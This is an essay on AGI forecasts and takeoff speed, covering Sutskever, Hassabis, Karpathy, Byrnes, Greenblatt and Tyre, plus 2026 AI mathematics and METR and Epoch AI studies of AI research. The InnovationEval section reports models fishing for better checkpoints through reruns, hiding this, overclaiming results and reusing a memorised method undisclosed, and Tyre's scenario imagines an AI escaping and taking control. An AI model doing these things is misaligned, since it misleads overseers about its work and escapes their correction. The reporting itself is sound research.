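Sutskever credits LeCun with the observation that people learn to drive in about ten hours. For LeCun, this shows that machines lack a world model. Patel asked how a teenager improves without anyone grading each drive, and Sutskever answered that the teenager has a value function, an internal estimate of how well things are going, which also appears in Sutton's design. Teenagers sense immediately how badly they are driving and correct themselves.

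Suppose a model works on a problem for 1,000 steps and goes wrong at step 100. The simplest form of reinforcement learning grades only the final answer. If that answer is wrong, training makes all 1,000 steps less likely, including the 99 good ones before the mistake, so it takes many attempts to single out the mistake. A value function adds an estimate of the chance of success after each step. If the estimate drops from 0.6 to 0.1 at step 100, the training signal for that step is 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5, while the signal for steps that hardly change the estimate is close to zero.

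Patel replied that the makers of DeepSeek's reasoning model had thought such estimates might be too hard to learn, because there are so many possible paths through a problem. Sutskever said this showed a lack of faith in deep learning.

Sutskever doesn't think value functions are the missing ingredient, though. He said developers could get the same results without them, only more slowly. He is interested in how robust the human value function is. He described a man who lost his emotions after brain damage. The man could still talk well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. Sutskever suspects that evolution built simple emotions into the human value function, and he isn't sure that pretraining can supply an equivalent.

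Evolution could also explain why people learn to drive so quickly. Sutskever recalled that at five he could recognise cars well enough to drive, although he had spent most of his life at home. So driving is weak evidence that people have a better way of learning. He puts more weight on maths and programming, because they are too recent for evolution to have prepared people to learn them. If people learn them quickly and reliably anyway, he said, they might "just have better machine learning, period".

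I think this inference is weaker than he suggests. People invented mathematical notation and programming languages, and kept the versions that people could learn. Mathematicians also rely on language and spatial imagination, which are much older than mathematics.

Sutskever said he had opinions about the underlying principle but that circumstances made it hard to discuss them, so the central part of his claim is secret. He also acknowledged that neurons might do more computation than people think, which would make the problem harder.

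### From scaling back to research

Sutskever calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, give or take a few years. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he expects another age of research from 2026 and thinks that scaling up AI models another 100 times would make a difference but not transform what they can do.

That prediction will take a while to test. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind paper, estimates that the computing power of the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year, so a 100-fold increase would take a little over three years. It also estimates that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year, mostly through many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs like the transformer. Research evidently continued during the age of scaling, since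 OpenAI released o1 in 2024.

Sutskever does have a good argument that a new idea could be found with little computing power. AlexNet, the 2012 program that persuaded much of the field to adopt neural networks, was trained on two graphics chips. No experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64 chips, which he equates to about two of today's. Patel pointed out that the transformer became the standard only after people had tested it at larger and larger scales. A laboratory could find the missing ingredient without an expensive training run that outsiders might notice, but it would probably need one to get the full benefit.

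Sutskever's target also differs from the usual idea of AGI. He argued that a human being isn't an AGI in that sense, because people lack most knowledge and rely on continual learning. He imagined releasing something like a "superintelligent 15-year-old", which would then learn to be a doctor or a programmer on the job. He expected a system that learns as well as a person to arrive in five to 20 years.

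### What Safe Superintelligence has disclosed

SSI had raised $3 billion by the time of the interview, and Sutskever said it had made good progress over the previous year. In July 2026 SSI announced a partnership with Nvidia, which invested in it and agreed to supply enough hardware to increase SSI's computing power about tenfold. According to NVIDIA (2026), Nvidia made the deal after getting rare access to SSI's research, and Sutskever said, "We have research that is worthy of scaling up." The deal is mild evidence that his research is promising, since Nvidia could look at the work, but Nvidia also makes money when AI companies buy its chips.

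Rumours followed in August. 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026) noted that SSI had published no research in two years. It also reported an investor's claim on a podcast that the company would release its first model that month, and another person's unverified account of a breakthrough in continual learning at a laboratory outside the leading group. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that SSI had raised $7 billion. Globes' Hebrew edition said the product was meant to overcome the memory limits of existing models and adapt to each user in real time. As of December 2026, SSI doesn't appear to have released a model or a paper.

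### Hassabis: a shorter forecast and the same high bar

Hassabis has shortened his AGI forecast considerably while keeping about the same standard for AGI. According to *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026), he said for a long time that AGI was at least five to ten years away, shortened that to three to five years at the start of 2026, and told The Wall Street Journal in October that it was two to three. *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (24matins, 2026) gives the date as 2028 or 2029. If the earliest of these forecasts dates from 2025, it put AGI between 2030 and 2035.

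At the end of 2025, Hassabis said that AGI might need one or two more breakthroughs on the scale of the transformer, and that scaling would be at least a key component of AGI. He doesn't appear to have updated that number since. 24matins reports that DeepMind still has several technical limits to overcome, so the shorter forecast seems to mean that he still thinks something is missing but expects solutions sooner.

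His fullest list from 2026 is in an interview that Chinese media carried in June, in 图灵人工智能's *让AI像爱因斯坦* (2026):

- **Asking the right questions.** Hassabis considers this the hardest part of science. DeepMind's AlphaGo found a move in 2016 that changed how people play Go, but he wants a system that could invent a game as deep and elegant as Go.
- **Consolidating memory.** Only a small part of any input is valuable, so he thinks filling a long context with everything is wasteful. A model should extract what matters and add it to what it knows without overwriting anything, perhaps in something like sleep. Google announced its sleep framework four months later.
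- **Understanding the physical world.** He said models get better at this the more video they see, and that DeepMind was building tests with marble runs and falling objects.

Hassabis's points about memory and physics repeat the calls for continual learning and world models, but invention is his own addition, and he proposes a test for it. In June he suggested training a system only on knowledge from before 1901 and seeing whether it could come up with special relativity, as Einstein did in 1905. Another version adds Einstein's other great papers of that year. In 2025 Hassabis had instead asked whether a system could come up with general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915, and said that "there's still something missing".

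Special relativity is the easier target. By 1899 the Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz had published nearly the right equations, so a model trained on that literature would have seen them. To match Einstein, it would also have had to give up the assumption that one universal time applies to everyone, which requires changing a concept and not just finding a formula.

Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon'* that Hassabis defines AGI as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. The Einstein test is an odd test of human-level cognition, because nearly every human would fail it. Hassabis answers that the brain is the only proof that general intelligence is possible, so AGI should match what brains have achieved at their best. His position is coherent, but a system could do almost all paid work for years before it met his definition.

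### Karpathy's decade of agents

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work after his first years at OpenAI, also told Patel in October 2025 that agents couldn't yet learn continually, use a computer well or handle images and sound as well as text. He considered these problems solvable but difficult. People in the industry had been calling 2025 the year of agents, but he said this would be the decade of agents, an estimate he based on a long career of watching such predictions.

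Like Sutskever, he complained that reinforcement learning wastes experience. He compared it to sucking supervision through a straw, because a long piece of work yields a single grade. He also raised a problem relevant to value functions, which is that if a model does the grading along the way, the model in training can learn to produce nonsense that happens to get a high grade.

Karpathy soon revised part of this forecast. In February 2026 he wrote that coding agents basically didn't work before December and basically have worked since. He doesn't appear to have withdrawn the ten-year estimate for the rest of his forecast. But he had doubted that agents would soon be much use for original code, and they improved sharply within two months, so even an expert well placed to foresee the improvement missed it.

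### Paradigm shifts and the abstraction barrier

*From AGI to ASI* separates evolutions of the current paradigm from paradigm shifts. Evolutions include much longer contexts, better memory, continual learning and training agents in interactive environments. Many researchers are working on these with the largest models, and the DeepMind team says some of them will be necessary for AGI. A paradigm shift would be a completely new architecture or training procedure. The team thinks shifts are almost impossible to predict and most likely to come after evolutions stop working. By this distinction, most of the missing ingredients Hassabis lists are evolutions, and they could arrive smoothly as additions to existing systems.

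The abstraction barrier, an idea from team member Alexander Lerchner, is the paper's strongest candidate for something that needs a shift. Models learn mainly from human writing, which already describes the world in concepts such as force and cause. Lerchner argues that a model can absorb and recombine these concepts but can't form new ones, because that takes an agent that experiences the world and connects it to symbols.

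To illustrate this, the team imagines training a modern model on as many tokens as usual, but only on the scientific knowledge people had before Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity, because it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism.

I agree with the prediction, but it doesn't distinguish models from people, because no person with only pre-Newtonian knowledge could have reached general relativity either. Getting there took more than two centuries after Newton, thousands of people and many experiments. Hassabis's test is fairer because a person did pass it. A model's failure would still be hard to interpret, since probably far less text survives from before 1901 than a leading model normally trains on.

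There is also evidence that neural networks can form concepts people don't have. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025) extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero that went beyond those in human games. They taught these concepts to four grandmasters, who then did better on positions that required them. AlphaZero hadn't learned from human games, so the result fits the DeepMind team's suggestion that reinforcement learning might be a way past the barrier. But developers now also train LLMs with a great deal of reinforcement learning, which weakens the premise that these models only inherit human abstractions.

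### The mathematics of 2026

In 2026 AI settled several open problems that had defeated mathematicians for generations. If models could only recombine what people already know, one would expect them to struggle with such problems, though they might still solve other open ones.

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is a statement about the zeros of a certain function. If true, it limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread out. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and a standard formula gives 78,628, an error of 130. The hypothesis implies that the formula's error for primes up to x is at most √x × ln x ÷ (8π), which is about 550 for a million.

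On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A 76,000-line version followed five days later. Alpöge guided the approach, but he said in remarks that Mowshowitz quoted that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The length of the proof doesn't show who had the decisive idea.

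The other three results are counterexamples:

- **Unit distances.** Four points at the corners of a square with sides of length one have four pairs exactly one unit apart. If the square leans over until it consists of two equilateral triangles, there are five. Paul Erdős conjectured in 1946 that for n points the largest possible number grows only barely faster than n, more slowly than n^(1+c) for any fixed c above zero. According to The Decoder, an internal OpenAI model disproved this in May, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.
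- **The Jacobian conjecture.** The rule that turns (x, y) into (x + y², y) stretches areas by the same factor everywhere, and another rule of the same kind undoes it, by turning (u, v) into (u − v², v). The conjecture said that an inverse like this always exists when the stretching factor is a constant other than zero. A counterexample found with Anthropic's Fable model showed by July that this is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), noted that it is extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force.
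- **Invariant subspaces.** A rotation of ordinary space keeps every point of its axis on the axis, so the axis is an invariant subspace. The problem asked whether every well-behaved linear operation on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space keeps some such part within itself. On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, with an operation that doesn't. An internal model found the argument, and computer proof checkers accepted a formal version, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras.

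*From AGI to ASI* uses the philosopher Margaret Boden's three levels of creativity to classify such work. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas, exploratory creativity finds new things within an existing framework, and transformative creativity produces a new framework. The DeepMind team puts AI's proofs mostly on the lower two levels. That seems right for the counterexamples, because each is an object that satisfies definitions people had already written down. For the invariant subspace question, mathematicians had already found counterexamples on other kinds of infinite-dimensional space in the 1970s and 1980s.

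But the results count against the paper's stronger suggestion that models might exceed people only through speed and memory. Tao's remark about brute force is hard to reconcile with that suggestion.

The Riemann proof could contain a new concept, because solving an old problem sometimes requires one. Around 1830, Évariste Galois developed the idea of a group, now used throughout mathematics, to explain why no general formula solves equations of the fifth degree. The evidence for a new concept would be other people using a definition from the proof in their own work, but the proof is only two weeks old. If they do, Alpöge's guidance will make it difficult to say whose concept it was.

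Mathematics can't settle the question about physical concepts, because a mathematical concept such as a group can be defined without experiments. Lerchner's claim is mainly about concepts that come from raw observation and have to hold up in experiments. People also chose all four problems, so the results don't meet Hassabis's requirement that AI should ask the right questions.

The DeepMind team infers that a real barrier could limit the growth of AI's intelligence to the speed of empirical science. That is plausible for chip manufacturing and biology, but much less so for research on AI software, which consists mostly of mathematics, code and experiments that run on computers. A system that couldn't have discovered relativity might still find a better way to train neural networks.

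## Steven Byrnes: a new brain-like paradigm and a very sharp takeoff

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, thinks LLMs will never reach AGI and that a different learning algorithm, closer to the brain's, eventually will. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) argues that once the new kind of AI does anything impressive, superintelligence will follow within two years and possibly within a week. By superintelligence he means AI that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. "Foom" is slang for such a leap. He hopes nobody finds the algorithm soon, because he expects the result to be dangerous. By his estimate, more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance instead treat LLMs as on a smooth path to superintelligence.

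### The cortex as proof that the algorithm exists

Byrnes starts with the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. It has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of neurons, and he thinks the whole sheet runs more or less one learning algorithm, which learns from scratch. The plan for a brain has to fit in the genome, and evolution had little time to change it after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet humans used this one design to invent farming, science and computers, none of which it evolved to do.

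Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories of what the layers of the cortex do. Byrnes argues that anyone with a complete and correct theory could write a program that sees, talks, does science and runs companies. Existing simulations of the cortex are only toy models, so he concludes that at least one very powerful learning algorithm is still undiscovered.

He expects such a system to pick up skills as people do. A person can learn to pilot an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot in a few hours, without anyone running a research project first. When Byrnes asks people who expect AGI from LLMs how an AI would learn to run a restaurant, they tend to describe collecting thousands of emails from restaurant owners or building a simulated restaurant for practice. Patel makes a similar complaint about building a training pipeline for each task, but he expects companies to fix the problem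 gradually.

### Why it would look useless until late

Byrnes thinks LLMs get nearly all their power from imitating human text. Imitation makes them useful early, because they start with what people already know, but he expects it to stop working near the limit of that knowledge. People don't learn by imitation in this sense. Someone who hears a remark she doesn't understand says "huh?", whereas an LLM in pretraining becomes more likely to produce the same remark in the same context. Children who grow up without a grammatical language invent one, as deaf children in Nicaragua did when they created a new sign language. Byrnes says an LLM trained without any grammatical text would never do that. A 2017 experiment by Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel weakens this example, because their groups of simulated agents developed a basic language without any human text. But those agents learned by cooperating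 on tasks rather than by imitating, which partly supports Byrnes's argument.

A learner that doesn't imitate has to work everything out for itself, so for a long time it would do nothing that an LLM couldn't do better. Byrnes compares it to AlphaZero, which learned board games without human examples. It took a lot of work to get AlphaZero to the level of a skilled human, and very little more to get it far past that. He thinks any obstacle that could keep a brain-like system from superintelligence would also keep it from doing intellectual work that LLMs can't do, so its developers would have already removed those obstacles by the time it could do such work.

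Human level wouldn't be a natural stopping point either. Developers could give the system more neurons, run it faster, copy it, and merge what the copies learned.

Byrnes starts counting only when the new paradigm is clearly relevant to AGI, a standard that LLMs keep raising. He accepts that decades of research might come before that point. Superintelligence could therefore still need a lot of research, but he claims most of it would happen while hardly anyone was paying attention.

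### His numbers

Byrnes guesses that going from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research. He estimates that the same gap takes millions of person-years in *AI 2027*. He expects the transition to last between zero and two years, where zero would mean that a single training run passed both levels, perhaps within the same week.

Byrnes thinks human-level AI needs only about one gaming graphics card, even for training from scratch. Elsewhere in the essay he puts the training compute at a thousandth of what companies used to train LLMs in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so a thousandth is 2 × 10²². He expects researchers to use something like ten H100s, Nvidia data-centre chips that each do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At full speed, ten would finish in 23 days, which fits his estimate of a couple of weeks to raise a system from nothing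 to adult level. One gaming card, at perhaps 10¹⁴ operations a second, would take over six years, though he guessed "many months". His estimates agree only to within a factor of ten or so, and he doesn't defend them in the essay. The 2 × 10²² total is also about a fifteenth of what Greenblatt thinks a human brain does in a lifetime.

If he is right about the computing power, tens of thousands of people could train a superintelligence, and governments would gain little from watching the largest data centres. He also expects no product before superintelligence arrives, because a small team wouldn't need revenue to pay for chips and its engineers would get more from improving the system than from preparing it for customers. World output would then not change unusually beforehand, so his scenario would fail Christiano's test for a slow takeoff.

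He put the arrival of the new paradigm "probably 5 to 25 years" away, or between 2030 and 2050, and stressed that nobody knows.

### A jump without self-improvement

Most people who expect a fast takeoff think AI will speed up AI research. Byrnes doesn't need that assumption, and he explains why with a rough formula from Bostrom:

speed of improvement = effort applied ÷ difficulty of improving

In *AI 2027*, improving AI is very hard and gets harder, but a huge population of AIs doing research makes up for it. If closing the gap to superintelligence takes 3 million person-years of work, doing it in a year takes the equivalent of 3 million researchers, which only AI could supply. If it takes 30 person-years, 30 people can do it in a year.

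Byrnes puts less weight on AI improving itself than Yudkowsky has. He thinks a system good enough at AI research to matter would be equally competent in every other field, so the dangerous step would already be over. Self-improvement could shorten the last part of an already short period.

### Objections he answers

Christiano's school would say that if a far better method existed, someone would have found it. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare where there is a lot of money to be made, but gives a few exceptions, including wheels on suitcases and the original Bitcoin. He also mentioned the Riemann hypothesis, which was still unsolved despite a million-dollar prize. AI helped prove it 17 months later, which fits his view that a valuable answer can stay hidden for a long time but is some evidence against his low opinion of LLMs. His examples are weak support, because nobody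 spent billions of dollars a year looking for a better suitcase. The cortex is his stronger reply, as he says himself.

Byrnes answers the objection that LLMs will reach superintelligence first by saying that they won't, "not soon, not ever", and that everyone will find out quite soon. His standard for AGI is an AI that writes a business plan, founds a company and takes it to a billion dollars of revenue a year without human help. No AI appears to have done this by December 2026, and the models that Hong tested on Epoch AI's own work still fell short of an employee.

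Others accept that a new paradigm is coming but expect LLM agents to discover it, as part of a continuous process of AI doing AI research. Byrnes predicted that LLMs would help only in the way that Google and programming libraries do. He added that he doesn't much care whether he is wrong about this, because he is writing about what happens after the discovery.

The hardest objection for him is that AI systems could get more copies, more speed and more neurons before they reach human level. These advantages could make up for other weaknesses and so spread out the progress. Byrnes replies that a smooth takeoff needs some slow obstacle to limit the rate of progress. The obstacle would have to let the system do impressive things but keep it below superintelligence after hundreds of person-years of work, and he can't think of one. If developers got stuck on a detail, they could look it up in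 roughly 100,000 neuroscience papers, which would make sense once someone understood the basic algorithm.

### Greenblatt's reply

Ryan Greenblatt, who also disputed Patel's diagnosis, replied at length beneath *Foom & Doom 1*. He suggested efficiency as a candidate for the slow obstacle. The first version of a brain-like algorithm might need 1,000 times as much computation as a human brain to match a top expert, while already beating people at some tasks. Closing that gap would take a lot of research. He therefore expects someone to use a big cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

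He also doubted that a simple core means quick progress. Someone could explain the core of a modern LLM in a 30-page guide, he wrote, but getting from there to the systems of 2025 took many years. He added that developers would want useful results early, so they could combine the new method with imitation. Byrnes answered that a person with an urge to repeat whatever they heard would learn worse. Greenblatt replied that LLMs don't simply repeat things, and that the question is whether developers can use human data somehow, not whether the brain does.

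Greenblatt then put numbers on the AlphaZero comparison. Between hours 15 and 40 of a training run, AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go without human games, went from about the level of the 1,000th-best player to somewhat above the best. Its total computation grew less than threefold in that time. But progress within one run can look misleadingly fast, so he estimated that ten times as much computation adds two to four standard deviations of skill. A player two standard deviations above the median is better than about 98% of players, and he put strongly superhuman play at 7.5 standard deviations above it. He estimated that getting from the 98% level to strongly superhuman play takes 30 to 300 times as much computation.

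For AI in general, he expected only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase around the level of top humans. If that rate held throughout, gaining the full 5.5 standard deviations would require a nearly 40,000-fold increase. The largest training runs grow about fourfold a year, so this would take more than seven years.

These numbers imply a slow takeoff only if the first useful version already uses a large cluster. If it ran on ten chips, developers with access to a cluster of 100,000 could move it there within weeks. That 10,000-fold increase would add 4.8 standard deviations at Greenblatt's rate. Byrnes and Greenblatt mainly disagree about how much compute the first useful version would use. Greenblatt's view is more plausible, since new methods usually begin inefficient and people with large clusters try them early, but nobody can check it for an algorithm that doesn't exist.

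He accepted part of the case. Doing as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime cost about $200,000 in 2025, and he expected that to fall to about $30,000 by 2030, which would let many more people try brain-sized experiments. He put the chance of AGI within a decade at around 20% even if LLM progress stalled.

### Twenty innovations instead of one

Another commenter questioned whether the brain's algorithm is simple. The genome has room for, say, 20 separate innovations, each hard to discover and making the brain somewhat smarter. Evolution works by small changes that have to be useful when they appear, so it couldn't have built an algorithm that does nothing until all 20 parts are in place. Developers who found the first few might get an AGI that was extremely expensive, or one about as capable as an unskilled worker, and would need years to find the others.

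Byrnes replied that a partial version wouldn't count as impressive, because it would do nothing LLMs can't. Another reader supported him with the example of a steam engine. Its inventors started with cruder engines that all worked, but someone copying a modern one part by part may get nothing until the last part is in. The comparison with copying is fair if developers find the algorithm by reverse-engineering the brain. If they invent their own method and improve it by testing, as they did with LLMs, they will probably see partial versions working.

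### Evidence from eight years of LLMs

Greenblatt's reply made Byrnes curious about how LLMs had improved. If thousands of small discoveries had each made training more efficient, a new paradigm would probably need thousands too. Byrnes (2026) argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that such discoveries improved efficiency much less than people think.

According to one estimate by Epoch AI, the computation needed to reach a given performance halves every eight months. Over eight years, that is 12 halvings, or a 4,096-fold gain. Byrnes finds less than a tenfold gain in the core learning algorithm between 2018 and early 2026, not counting the transformer or a 2022 correction to how developers balance model size against training text. Up to threefold comes from running only part of the network for each token. Five other changes together contribute less than 1.5-fold, and he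 allows another twofold for tricks that researchers hadn't measured. Multiplying these upper limits gives 3 × 1.5 × 2 = 9.

Byrnes relies heavily on *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), which re-examined an estimated 22,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Small-scale experiments on key innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and Gundlach and colleagues estimated that the innovations they hadn't tested added less than another tenfold, for a total under 100-fold. Byrnes attributes most of the rest to scale. If transformers were five times as efficient as their predecessors in small models and 50 times as efficient in large ones, the estimate would show a further tenfold gain as models grew, even though nobody had improved the algorithm.

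Byrnes checked his account against nanochat, a small model by Karpathy that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train and nanochat costs $73, which is 600 times less. He splits this into a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from software tuned to the chips and 8 from better data. He chose these factors to fit the total, so they show only that his account is possible.

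A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* objected that Byrnes had left out the biggest gains, which came from reinforcement learning. It lets a small model match a much larger one that has only had pretraining, so it is also an efficiency gain, and it made advanced maths and programming possible. This is a strong objection. Byrnes does list reinforcement learning as important, but in a separate category that he doesn't count as efficiency. With it included, the history of LLMs looks less like one discovery followed by small adjustments.

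In July 2026 Byrnes added a note to the original essay that points to this work. He argues that any long series of improvements in LLMs came mostly from their dependence on data and computing power, which brain-like AI wouldn't share. He may be right, but both differences are predictions about an algorithm nobody has discovered yet. Byrnes calls the comparison with LLMs weak evidence either way, and says he has no experience of training them.

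### Are LLMs only research tools?

Byrnes's prediction that LLMs would remain ordinary research tools is easier to test. In October 2026 Epoch AI published the first results of InnovationEval, which tests whether an AI can invent a machine-learning method as good as one that people recently invented. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe asking two models to match Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

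GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had to develop a new post-training technique that beat a strong existing baseline. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. They had to think of ideas, program them, run experiments, analyse the results and decide when to stop.

Neither came close to SDPO. Judged generously, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the baseline, but it made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared the methods after similar amounts of training time and left out improvements that broke the rules of the task, the figure fell to 15%. Sol also seems to have copied earlier methods it could see. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance, though Fable 5 claimed in its write-up that it did.

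Both models made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping good scores. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical runs will average about 1.5 points above the true level. The transcripts show that both models recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, while Sol didn't mention them at all.

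Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training but still didn't fully solve the task. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory, without saying so. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several bad experiments. Even when Epoch AI gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, it fell short of the original result. So the models had trouble both finding an idea and carrying it out.

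This supports Byrnes, but the test covers only one invention, which Epoch AI chose because it had worked. Most ideas that researchers try fail, and a good human researcher with the same 3,000 hours might also have failed to match SDPO. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) reports a similar weakness in agents working on the central questions of good papers that weren't yet public. It attributes their failures to a lack of creativity and judgement.

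The evidence on everyday research work goes against him. The evaluation group METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the 80% figure.

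Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much researchers' effective labour must have grown if AI has doubled the pace of AI progress. Progress also depends on computing power, which AI didn't speed up, so research on better methods must be going two to three times as fast. If labour and experiments matter equally to that research, its speed rises with the square root of labour, so labour must have grown four- to ninefold. Discoveries also get harder as the easy ones run out, which brings her estimate to about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold. The calculation is sensitive to its assumptions, and Cotra calls it very uncertain, but even half that increase would be far more than a search engine or a programming library provides.

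LLMs already seem to be much more than the ordinary tools Byrnes expected, though in public tests they fall well short of inventing a new paradigm. His scenario could still happen, and might even happen faster. If AI multiplies researchers' labour by ten, a team of ten could do his 30 person-years of work in under four months instead of three years. A small group could buy much of that help, because the strongest public models are nearly as good as the ones companies keep to themselves. But large companies would have the same help and far more chips, so they would be at least as likely as a small group to develop the new paradigm first.

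## Adding the ingredient to an existing model or training a new one

The brain-like learner in *Foom & Doom 1* would start from nothing, so it would gain little from what LLMs already know. Eli Tyre, who writes about AI risk on the forum LessWrong, describes a jump that depends on that knowledge, in which developers add one last ingredient to a system that already surpasses people in most other ways. How fast the jump could happen depends partly on whether developers can add the ingredient to a trained model or have to train a new one.

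### Zero breakthroughs or one

In a 2023 TED talk, Eliezer Yudkowsky made what he called a wild guess that AI smarter than humanity would come after "zero to two more breakthroughs the size of transformers". Tyre noticed that other people give similar ranges but rarely discuss which number is right. He argued that needing no more breakthroughs would mean a very different world from needing one.

If no ingredient is missing, developers can improve models by doing more of what they already do. Each new model handles longer and harder work than the last, and successive models progress from the level of an intern to that of a junior developer and eventually a leading researcher. Tyre thought the last steps might take only weeks or months, but he expected no break in the sequence. The process would require a huge industrial effort, which governments could restrict.

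If LLMs lack only one technique, they may become superhuman in several fields but can't do open-ended research by themselves until somebody adds it. Tyre's example is a way for a deployed AI to reorganise its concepts in response to experience. Current models already know far more than any person, think faster, and can keep a whole book in working memory. The first system with the missing technique would have these advantages from the start, so Tyre says it would be "born superhuman". It might be as primitive for its kind as GPT-2 was for an LLM and still be the most capable thing on the planet. If its goals also conflicted with human interests, Tyre would expect it to escape, copy itself and take control within hours or days. Governments would have trouble preventing this, because the decisive step would be one researcher's idea.

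Greenblatt replied that the first version of a new method usually improves only a little on existing methods, and better versions follow. He gave the example of reasoning models, which improved gradually. OpenAI had a prototype by November 2023, ten months before it released o1. Companies also test ideas at small scale first, which smooths progress, although the gaps between their big training runs can make it less smooth.

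He then roughly estimated a 10% chance of a large breakthrough that produces very powerful AI in about a month from a starting point well below that. He put about 40%, with a lot of uncertainty, on a milder case, in which very powerful AI arrives while a method invented within the past year is making progress substantially faster. Neither figure is the probability that LLMs lack an ingredient. Only the 10% case resembles Tyre's jump, and even that would take about a month rather than days.

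Tyre had partly anticipated this reply. He accepted that the first version might not be very good, but thought a company that saw it do something new would be tempted to apply it to a bigger model or train it for longer. This is plausible, and if he is right, the time it takes to scale up a promising method matters most.

Another reply questioned the unit of measurement, citing an Epoch AI estimate that the transformer accounts for 23% of the improvement in algorithms since its publication. On that estimate, the later, mostly smaller improvements together contributed more than three times as much as the transformer. Algorithms could therefore improve by several transformers' worth without another big breakthrough, although Byrnes thinks people overestimate how much the smaller improvements contributed.

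Yudkowsky's later writing leaves the number open. In *Could LLMs advance all the way to superintelligence?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares say it isn't clear whether LLMs can reach superintelligence. They add that researchers keep overcoming old limits, and that other approaches might succeed soon even if LLMs don't.

### A toy example

How much one missing ability matters depends on how abilities combine. On a scale where a human expert scores 1 for every ability, a hypothetical model might score 10 for knowledge, 10 for speed, 5 for working memory and 0.05 for learning on the job.

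Suppose the weakest ability sets the model's output. Learning is the weakest, at 0.05, so raising it to 1 multiplies the output by 20. That is not a takeoff, because learning is still the weakest ability and the model is only as good as the expert.

Now suppose that output is the geometric mean, which for four scores is the fourth root of their product:

before: (10 × 10 × 5 × 0.05)^(1/4) = 25^(1/4) ≈ 2.2

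after: (10 × 10 × 5 × 1)^(1/4) = 500^(1/4) ≈ 4.7

The same improvement in learning now only about doubles output, and the model was already ahead of the expert before it.

Tyre's argument requires a model that is well short of an expert before the change and far ahead of one just after it. Neither rule gives that result, but a rule with a threshold does. The other abilities count for little until the learning score reaches the threshold, and in full after that. For example, output could equal the learning score until that score reaches 1, and the geometric mean from then on.

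Greenblatt's point is that the learning score wouldn't go from 0.05 to 1 in one step. It has to double about 4.3 times, which takes 26 months if it doubles every six months and 13 months if it doubles every three. This is the six-month case:

| Month | Learning score | Output if the weakest ability decides | Output as geometric mean | Output with a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 2.2 | 0.05 |
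| 6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.1 |
| 12 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 3.2 | 0.2 |
| 18 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 3.8 | 0.4 |
| 24 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 4.5 | 0.8 |
| 26 | 1 | 1 | 4.7 | 4.7 |

Anyone who measured learning would see it improve for two years, but with a threshold, output would still jump almost fivefold at the end. Greenblatt and Tyre could therefore both be right, he that the ingredient improves gradually and Tyre that its effect is sudden. People would have warning of the jump if they measured learning and took the trend seriously.

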